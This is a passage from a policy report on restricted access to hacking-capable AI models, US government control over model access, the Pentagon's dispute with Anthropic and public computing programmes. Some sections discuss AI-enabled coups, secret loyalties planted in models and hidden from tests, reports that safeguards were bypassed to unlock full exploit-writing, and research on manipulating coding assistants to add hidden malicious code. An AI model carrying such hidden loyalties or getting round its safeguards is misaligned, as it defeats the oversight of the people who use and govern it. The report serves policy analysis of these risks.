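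OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber days after delaying its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* notes that filters on OpenAI's commercial models already blocked most cybersecurity requests. The Daybreak program removes many of these filters for approved users. OpenAI seems to have kept this split between commercial and less-restricted models for the newer generation. When Anthropic compared its models with Astra in November, it used a version called GPT-6 Cyber for the hacking test.

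The two companies' methods have become more alike. In October, Anthropic opened all three tiers of its verification scheme to applications and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier.

| Programme | Who gets access | How the company selects them | Financial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | Anthropic chose them for the harm that an attack on their software could do | Up to $100 million in credits |
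| Cyber Verification Program, three tiers from October 2026 | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Identity checks, security requirements and, for higher tiers, evidence of expertise | Paid access |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, from February 2026 | Planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Identity checks, with further vetting for less restricted models | A parallel $10 million grant programme |
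| Daybreak, from May 2026 | Approved defenders and security companies | Approval for a tier suited to their work | $1 billion in subsidised access over six months |

Subsidies matter because defenders with large codebases need a lot of inference. Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview after the credits ran out was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 respectively. OpenAI's $1 billion is for organisations that could not easily pay such prices for long, such as state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

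### What defenders have gained

Anthropic reported in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the company's own count of flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. A few of the discoveries are easier to judge because Anthropic has published the details and the software's maintainers have fixed the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

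The figures for repairs are limited evidence about the effects of restricted access. CyberScoop reported in June that users of Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At the time, the product used Claude Opus 4.8, which was already public. OpenAI said in April that its own scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws. It gave that figure on the day it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model, so that model cannot have been responsible.

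These counts do not compare members of a programme with similar organisations outside it, so it is unclear how many of the flaws a public model would also have found, or how many attacks the fixes prevented. Restricting a model makes these questions harder to answer, because few outsiders can check the developer's claims. AISI did test Mythos Preview and judged it a significant advance on earlier models, but could not say whether it could break into well-defended systems.

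OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for complex hacking tasks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them and Sol 1.5%. This suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber's relaxed refusals make a large practical difference to vetted testers, and they would make the same difference to a criminal who stole a tester's account.

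Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that it does not break anything else. Faulty updates can cause wide disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Users then have to install the patch, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that attackers may strike before users install it. A model that finds thousands of flaws can therefore leave volunteer maintainers with more reports than they can handle.

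OpenAI's Patch the Planet project addresses this problem more directly than access to a model does. TestingCatalog reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits validate the model's findings, remove duplicates, reassess their severity and write patches before the maintainers see the final work. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part, including Python and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for similar work on open-source software, but credits alone do not provide engineers to review findings and write patches.

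### Who gets chosen

Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after Mythos Preview appeared, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A developer's choice of who gets access can determine which security vendors have the best product to sell, and the applicants may include its own competitors. Ee and colleagues suggest that an independent body could vet applicants when the developer has a conflict of interest. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it also said that such a body might be the best home for large security projects in the medium term, but Anthropic still makes the decisions about its own verification scheme.

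The early members were mostly large American companies. In April, OpenAI named members including Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Oracle, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Starting with such firms makes sense because organisations around the world use their software. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Germany benefits too. But Microsoft cannot find the mistakes in that hospital's own network, and the German authorities cannot judge the danger from a model they have never used.

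European governments were in this position in April. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports on POLITICO's interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing Mythos Preview with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. AISI, by contrast, had already tested the model, and the British AI minister said it had acted on the findings.

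The Decoder attributes much of the difference to technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but slow recruitment and rigid pay had made it hard to hire specialists. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, which would have triggered binding legal obligations. However, EU guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service sold in the EU.

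Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks. Europe's position may have improved in June, when ENISA and NATO joined Glasswing, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. However, membership is a weak guarantee of access, since a US export-control directive that month suspended all access to the successor model, Mythos 5.

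OpenAI has answered the criticism by saying that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria that it can apply automatically, so that small organisations qualify as well as large ones. This would reduce favouritism, though OpenAI would still write the criteria, and an identity check does not establish what a person intends. Anthropic has replied that it would like to admit far more users, perhaps hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals, but that in June neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to do so safely. Meanwhile, many defenders with legitimate uses have complained that frontier models often refuse their requests.

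Vetting thus gives more users access to a capability, but the developer keeps authority over it. A bank's security team depends on the developer as much as the hypothetical cyber-defence agency described earlier does.

### From managing access to promoting it

A hospital that passes every check may still gain little from its account. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and port authorities have spent too little on security for years and must compete with banks for scarce specialists. Attackers often left them alone because skilled hackers were few, but cheap AI could change that. Ee and Kraprayoon say that restricting a model gives defenders time, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for helping the weakest defenders use that time.

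That time may be short, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to start by deciding whom to help first. They would favour energy, water, transport and communications, since the usual American definition of critical infrastructure is broad enough to include shopping malls. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. A well-protected power grid might be running again within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days.

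The next step is to turn models into tools that a hospital can run without disrupting its work. National laboratories could provide simulated control systems for safe testing, and hospital staff could report what fails. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give security firms a reason to build products for customers they now neglect.

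Hospitals would then need people to install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside the organisations, perhaps through a national service scheme, and helping allied countries in the same way. They hope that banks and pension funds will contribute, because cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This would take more money and public administration than a developer's access programme, and the proposal has no overall budget.

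The companies have since adopted the part of this approach that reaches small defenders through products they already use. In August, OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 large security providers. Anthropic said it was working with vendors to build Mythos 5 into their tools. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly. A hospital that receives only a security alert or a suggested patch cannot ask the model for an exploit, so the developer can serve it with much less vetting.

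This could suit the power company, since its supplier would handle the model, but it would also make the supplier a more valuable target. Attackers once hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' IT management software. The update affected 18,000 customers, and the attackers broke into some of them, including government agencies. A vendor with a Mythos-class model inside its product would have both access to its customers' networks and a tool for finding their weaknesses.

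## Governments deciding who may use a model

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided on their own who could use their hacking models. That month the US government began taking part in these decisions, and for 18 days it had the final say over who could use two of Anthropic's models. An elected government has a better claim to make such decisions than a company does, so its involvement partly addresses the complaint that unelected developers are making public policy. But a president also commands an army, so anyone worried about AI-enabled coups has reason to ask who checks the government's decisions about access.

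### A voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, uses classified benchmarks to test how well AI models can hack. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

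The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the government sees the model earlier than it would in a review before public release. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The government has good security reasons to take part in these decisions. A developer can check a security firm's registration and its testers' certificates, but will seldom know whether a foreign intelligence service controls the firm, while the NSA might know. Officials can also see when two companies are looking for flaws in the same software, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such searches and the distribution of patches. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks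 and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The president issued the order under his general authority over federal agencies, and developers remain free to ignore the review. One clause says the order can't be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. However, Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warned that companies might come to feel obliged to comply, because the order sets up processes for reviewing models and selecting partners.

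### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model that had been broadly available. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

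The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) uses press reports to explain the government's worry. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. If that was true, an attacker could have done the same without passing any vetting.

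Commerce claimed two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets it place interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this fear had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

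Commerce also had to treat access to a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it lacked that power.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the leader in AI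 "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It told the government who was taking part and described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release. Commerce ended the directive against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

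The directive was brief, but it probably made sharing models with the government less voluntary. Any developer invited to share a model now knew that the government could cut off customers' access to it overnight with a single letter.

### Who chose the partners

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, identified the programme as Gold Eagle and said that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval.

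The report and the denial could both be accurate. The official denied approving releases, whereas CNBC's sources described the choice of recipients. The June order openly provides for the government to help with that choice. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 does not establish whether the government chose the partners, because telling the government who they are is different from letting it pick them. The government's role is clearer for Mythos 5, since the Commerce letter of 26 June determined which organisations could have it back.

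Companies were keen to become trusted partners, but nobody outside the administration understood how membership worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The administration finished the framework for the voluntary review within the 60 days the order had called for. But on 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

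Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI. Large companies had seen the framework, but the administration had largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller rival has to guess. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem, because once they release the weights, they can't limit access to trusted partners.

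The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. It has put more emphasis on companies policing themselves through the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The force's first instruction to the industry was to report runaway AI agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*.

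Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Those commitments cover how companies monitor their models, not who may use them. The government does have a part in deciding who may use Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, at least, because it helps review applications.

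### What an excluded user could do

Suppose a water company applies to use a restricted model and hears nothing. It can ask the developer, which may refuse at its own discretion or explain that the government has a say. It can also ask the White House, which says it does not approve releases. The company has no written decision to challenge, and the June order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

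The 12 June directive gave users something more definite to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. But Commerce ended the directive later that month, and courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies. If the case goes no further, a future administration could try the same interpretation of export law again.

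A formal ban is therefore easier to challenge in court than an informal list, even though it does more damage at first. A government that wanted to avoid the courts would have reason to prefer the list.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon before the June orders over what the military may do with a model it has bought. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

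In February 2026, after the talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. The designation also lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as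 supply chain risk* quotes her decision.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law covers. The ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

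By then the president had applied the Pentagon's position to every supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, requires national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system they depend on without government approval. As far as the law allows, the agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see the contract rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

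The Pentagon has a strong argument here. No general would accept tanks that the manufacturer could switch off during a war, and a company that could switch off an army's AI would itself hold dangerous power. This kind of control would also make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in the AI.

Anthropic's restrictions were not hidden, however, and they resemble the refusals that have helped to stop coups. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and intelligence analysts, a supplier may be one of the few parties outside the chain of command that can refuse. The memorandum replaces that check with the law and the responsibility of commanders. It prohibits unlawful surveillance, though the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its language on civil liberties as lip service. A promise to use AI only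 for lawful purposes restrains an executive if somebody else can find out what it is doing and dispute its reading of the law. That may be difficult with mass surveillance, which is usually secret.

Congress could decide which uses of autonomous weapons to prohibit, since neither a company nor the Pentagon seems the right body to make the final decision. That would address the objection that a private firm is setting military policy, without leaving the armed forces to set their own limits.

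### Could the list itself create exclusive access?

During the 30-day review, only the developer and the government have the new model. That lead would matter most if AI were speeding up AI research. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the model during this period, but unless the terms are published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials may only test it or may also use it to break into other people's systems.

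In the worked illustration, extra holders made a seizure of power less likely only if they could block one another and acted independently. Even a list of more than 100 partners may not meet these conditions. A bank that might lose its place on the list without explanation has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. It would also be using the model to find flaws in its own network, so it would not learn how the president's staff were using the model.

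The officials who run the system are not independent of one another either, so in the illustration their agencies are closer to one holder than to several. The June order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others, all of which answer to the president. An agency that exempts a company from the memorandum's rule on ending contracts must report this to two presidential advisers, but the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress.

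Judge Lin concluded that the same administration had punished an AI company for criticism, which makes the danger of political favouritism more credible. Her finding is not evidence that anyone has used the partner list this way. However, such abuse would be hard to detect if the list and its criteria were secret, because an excluded critic could not show that similar applicants had been accepted.

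If the government were removed from the process, the developer would have sole access to its newest model for longer, and the NSA might not learn what the model could do. It is safer for both the developer and the government to know about a model than to leave it to either alone, because each can watch the other. They could also check each other when choosing users jointly, if each had to explain its objections to an outside party.

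### Remedies

Publishing the criteria would be the simplest reform. The order calls only for the benchmarking to be classified, so the government could publish its rules for choosing partners without revealing any test questions. It has a reason to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, since developers could train models to score just below the threshold and foreign states could learn what worries the NSA. If Commerce wants to use export controls again, Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control based on technical parameters, which would apply to every developer, instead of sending letters to one company.

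Congress would have to pass a law before applicants could appeal to the courts, because the order expressly denies users any enforceable right. Applicants would also need a written decision, with reasons, from the official responsible for it, and a fast procedure. The appeals court ruled seven months after the Pentagon's first action against Anthropic, and a restricted model may have a successor after such a wait. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the majority did in Washington, so appeals would probably overturn arbitrary exclusions more often than judgments about risk.

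Forethought proposes giving legislators the same strategic capabilities as the head of state. Opposition members could then test the government's claims about a model and prepare for how the president might use it. Access would be of little use without staff and a budget for inference. It would also need separate monitoring, with logs held by an auditor who answers to the legislature, because the executive could learn its opponents' plans by reading them. Legislators would not need full hacking tools for any of this.

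The memorandum already tells agencies to buy AI from several vendors so that they don't depend on one. This protects the government from a supplier that fails or proves disloyal, but it does less to restrain the government itself. If agencies drop every company that insists on limits, the remaining vendors will all have agreed to the same terms, and if one of them refuses an official's request, the official can turn to another. Having several suppliers would check the executive only if the law protected a supplier that refused an illegal order.

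Allied governments have the weakest position. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had joined Glasswing, but the June directive still applied to them, and the exemption two weeks later was for American organisations. The memorandum provides for sharing intelligence about foreign AI with allies but does not cover their use of American models. A foreign agency that loses access can do little except complain through diplomats.

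An agreement could name the allied agencies in advance, let them test a model at the same time as the NSA, and require notice and reasons before any suspension. Defensive work could continue while the governments talked. Each additional agency would give thieves another target, so the list should be short, but that is no reason to limit it to one country. A president willing to break the agreement could still cut off access overnight as long as the models run on American companies' computers. To be sure of keeping a model, an ally needs a copy of its weights and enough of its own compute to run it.

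## Public and shared computing power

An ally that obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply. University researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Several governments have responded by building public supercomputers or paying for time on private ones. These programmes are still tiny compared with the companies' data centres.

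### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs report greater concentration, attributing over two-thirds to just three companies. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds, which are only a rough guide to how useful the chips are in practice.

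The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the margins of error are too wide to say whether OpenAI or DeepMind was using more. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest powers advertising, search and social media feeds. Even a frontier developer can depend on a rival for chips, as Anthropic does when it rents from Google.

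Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned about 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total.

Governments once had the biggest AI supercomputers, such as Summit at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which was the fastest in 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025. Its data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the real shift may have been larger because governments tend to publicise their machines more than companies do.

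### How a public programme works

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that belong to national laboratories, universities and companies, and has no large computer of its own. Public agencies pay for the public machines, and companies contribute chip time, software or access to models.

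Suppose a university team wants to know whether someone could plant a secret loyalty in an open-weight model and hide it from standard tests. If the team works at an American institution, it can send NAIRR a proposal that explains the research and estimates how much computing it needs. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes a monthly cycle in which proposals that arrive by the 15th get an answer by the end of the month. Successful projects last 12 months. NAIRR later added a faster type of award, which takes two weeks, and closer partnerships with some of the companies, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

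The team then reports after one month and after three, and writes a three-page final report. The NAIRR Pilot instructions from 2024 also require all results to be "open and publishable". This lets the public see the research it paid for and stops companies from using the programme for private product research. But this team might discover a way to hide a loyalty that nobody can yet detect, and publishing it immediately could help a plotter. A better rule for such work would let the team share its findings with developers and auditors first and publish later.

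The companies' contributions raise a different problem, because a researcher may be studying a company with that company's help. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. Marciniak accepts that cloud credits give universities tools they could not otherwise afford, but warns that they may steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make results harder to reproduce. A public machine would be safer for work that could embarrass a developer.

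NSF says NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. The pilot had been due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a lasting service and has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money is for a national portal, user support, training and coordination, so it will make existing computers easier to use but will not add a large new one. NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to provide one (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

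### How other programmes differ

CalCompute would be more independent of the companies, because SB 53 calls for a fully publicly owned cloud platform. Once the state funds the project, a consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest groups and AI experts would design the platform, estimate its cost and recommend who may use it.

The European Union has gone further with public ownership. Its joint supercomputing body buys machines together with the countries that host them, and its "AI factories" add training and technical help for researchers and small companies. The largest machine is JUPITER in Germany. The planned gigafactories would be several times bigger and rely heavily on private investors. Britain's AI Research Resource uses machines at universities, mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol. In India, private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays up to 40%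 of the price of using them for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

The table compares the programmes. The figures for Europe, Britain and India are from 2025.

| Programme | Owner of the machines | Size or budget | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Laboratories, universities and companies | $35 million for the operations centre | Running, with over 800 projects by September 2026 |
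| CalCompute (California) | Public | No money yet | Plan |
| AI factories (EU) | The EU and host countries | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER | 19 sites chosen, some running |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Public and private partners | €20 billion fund for up to five sites, each with about 100,000 chips | Plan |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Universities | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI and about 1,000 in Dawn, at Cambridge | Running, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
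| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 chips, from a mission budget of about $1.2 billion | Running |

India had more chips than the others, but they are spread over many providers and no single project could use them all. This matters little to a start-up that needs eight chips, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to train a large model, which requires thousands of closely connected chips.

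### Public machines and private clusters

According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the largest public AI supercomputer in May 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the largest private one was xAI's Colossus. El Capitan has about 44,500 AI chips, 22% of the 200,000 that Colossus had. By mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. El Capitan's chips are roughly as fast as H100s, so it has about 6% of New Carlisle's computing power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since become the largest, so the gap is now wider.

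Most researchers can't use El Capitan, because it mainly serves the American nuclear weapons programme. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge is open to outside scientists and has the computing power of about 14,600 H100s, or 2% of New Carlisle's. If it did nothing else and ran at 40% of its peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, Frontier would need about 200 days to carry out 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, could have done this in 15 days. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took five times as many operations and would take Frontier nearly three years.

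An ordinary research team receives much less. The cloud company Voltage Park has promised NAIRR a million hours of H100 time (Voltage Park, *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025). That equals 114 chips running for a year, enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, about four times. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have provided the same amount of computing in about 35 minutes. If NAIRR divided Voltage Park's million hours equally among 800 projects, each would get eight chips for less than a week. Voltage Park is one of more than 25 private partners, so the whole programme offers more, but not enough to change the comparison much.

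This is still enough for useful research on small and open-weight models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that studied whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. That question is close to the problem of secret loyalties. NAIRR also supports a facility at Northeastern University that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Researchers at Cornell built a simulation to test how well AI systems handle knots and found that the systems did worse as the knots became more complex.

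Public computing power can help scientists develop methods for inspecting models. But it isn't enough to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on the newest frontier model, because the developer has the weights. Researchers need the developer's cooperation for that, or a law that compels it.

The planned European gigafactories might narrow the gap in training. Each site would have 100,000 chips. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says can do 2.3 times the work of an H100, the site would have a third of New Carlisle's mid-2026 computing power. A university or a group of companies could train a very capable model there. But by the time a site opens, the largest private clusters will probably be bigger too.

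### The same model with less inference

Compute also limits how much people can do with a model that somebody else has trained. In 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If a university laboratory had full access to the same model but could pay for only 30 agents, Anthropic would still have about a thousand times as many agents at work.

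How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a project needs 30,000 hours of work that agents can do in parallel, followed by 100 hours that one agent must do in sequence. The company finishes in 101 hours, or about four days, and the laboratory in 1,100 hours, or about 46 days. The company is about 11 times as fast, rather than a thousand times, because extra agents do not shorten the final stage. If all the work had to be done in sequence, both would finish at the same time.

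The advantage is greatest when the agents search for something rare, such as a serious flaw in well-tested software. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The table compares 30 attempts with 30,000.

| Chance of success per attempt | With 30 attempts | With 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Almost 100% |
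| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

On easy problems, the laboratory does nearly as well as the company. On problems of medium difficulty, the company almost always succeeds and the laboratory almost always fails, although both use the same model. The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. Someone also has to check what the agents produce.

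Cost explains why a laboratory might stop at 30 agents. If each agent wrote a million tokens a day at Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million, 30 agents would cost about $440,000 a year for output alone, and 30,000 would cost about $440 million. A developer running its own model pays only for the computing, which should cost less than the price it charges others.

Unequal access to inference is a serious weakness in proposals to prevent coups by giving more people the same model, such as Forethought's proposal for legislators. If the head of state can run 30,000 agents to plan a campaign and the opposition can run 30, the opposition will miss many options that the other side finds. An access rule therefore needs to specify an amount of inference as well as a model.

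An auditor could need less computing power than the developer, because checking work often takes less effort than doing it. A law could give the auditor inference equal to 1% of what the developer uses internally. In the example above, that would be 300 agents, enough to check a sample of the work done by the developer's agents but probably not enough to search for rare flaws as thoroughly as they do. The auditor would also need to run its agents where the developer could not read the results first.

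Public clusters could help by reserving time for inference instead of training. A university or legislature could then run a good open-weight model on them without a company's permission. However, its model would be some months behind the best, and it would have only a thousandth of the agents.

### What public computing costs

Much of the money spent on public computing goes to the companies whose power it is meant to offset. Programmes that buy machines usually need Nvidia chips, and those that rent time usually pay a large cloud company. The spending can still be useful, since a university that owns its machine can choose what to run on it. But buying from a dominant supplier is unlikely to weaken it.

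Supercomputers also fall behind quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If that continued, a public machine that matched the leader when it opened would have a sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later. A government that wanted to keep up would have to pay repeatedly, and the price of the leading machine has almost doubled each year. Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware, compared with $600 million each for El Capitan and Frontier. It seems more sensible to aim for a steady supply of time on good machines than for a single impressive purchase.

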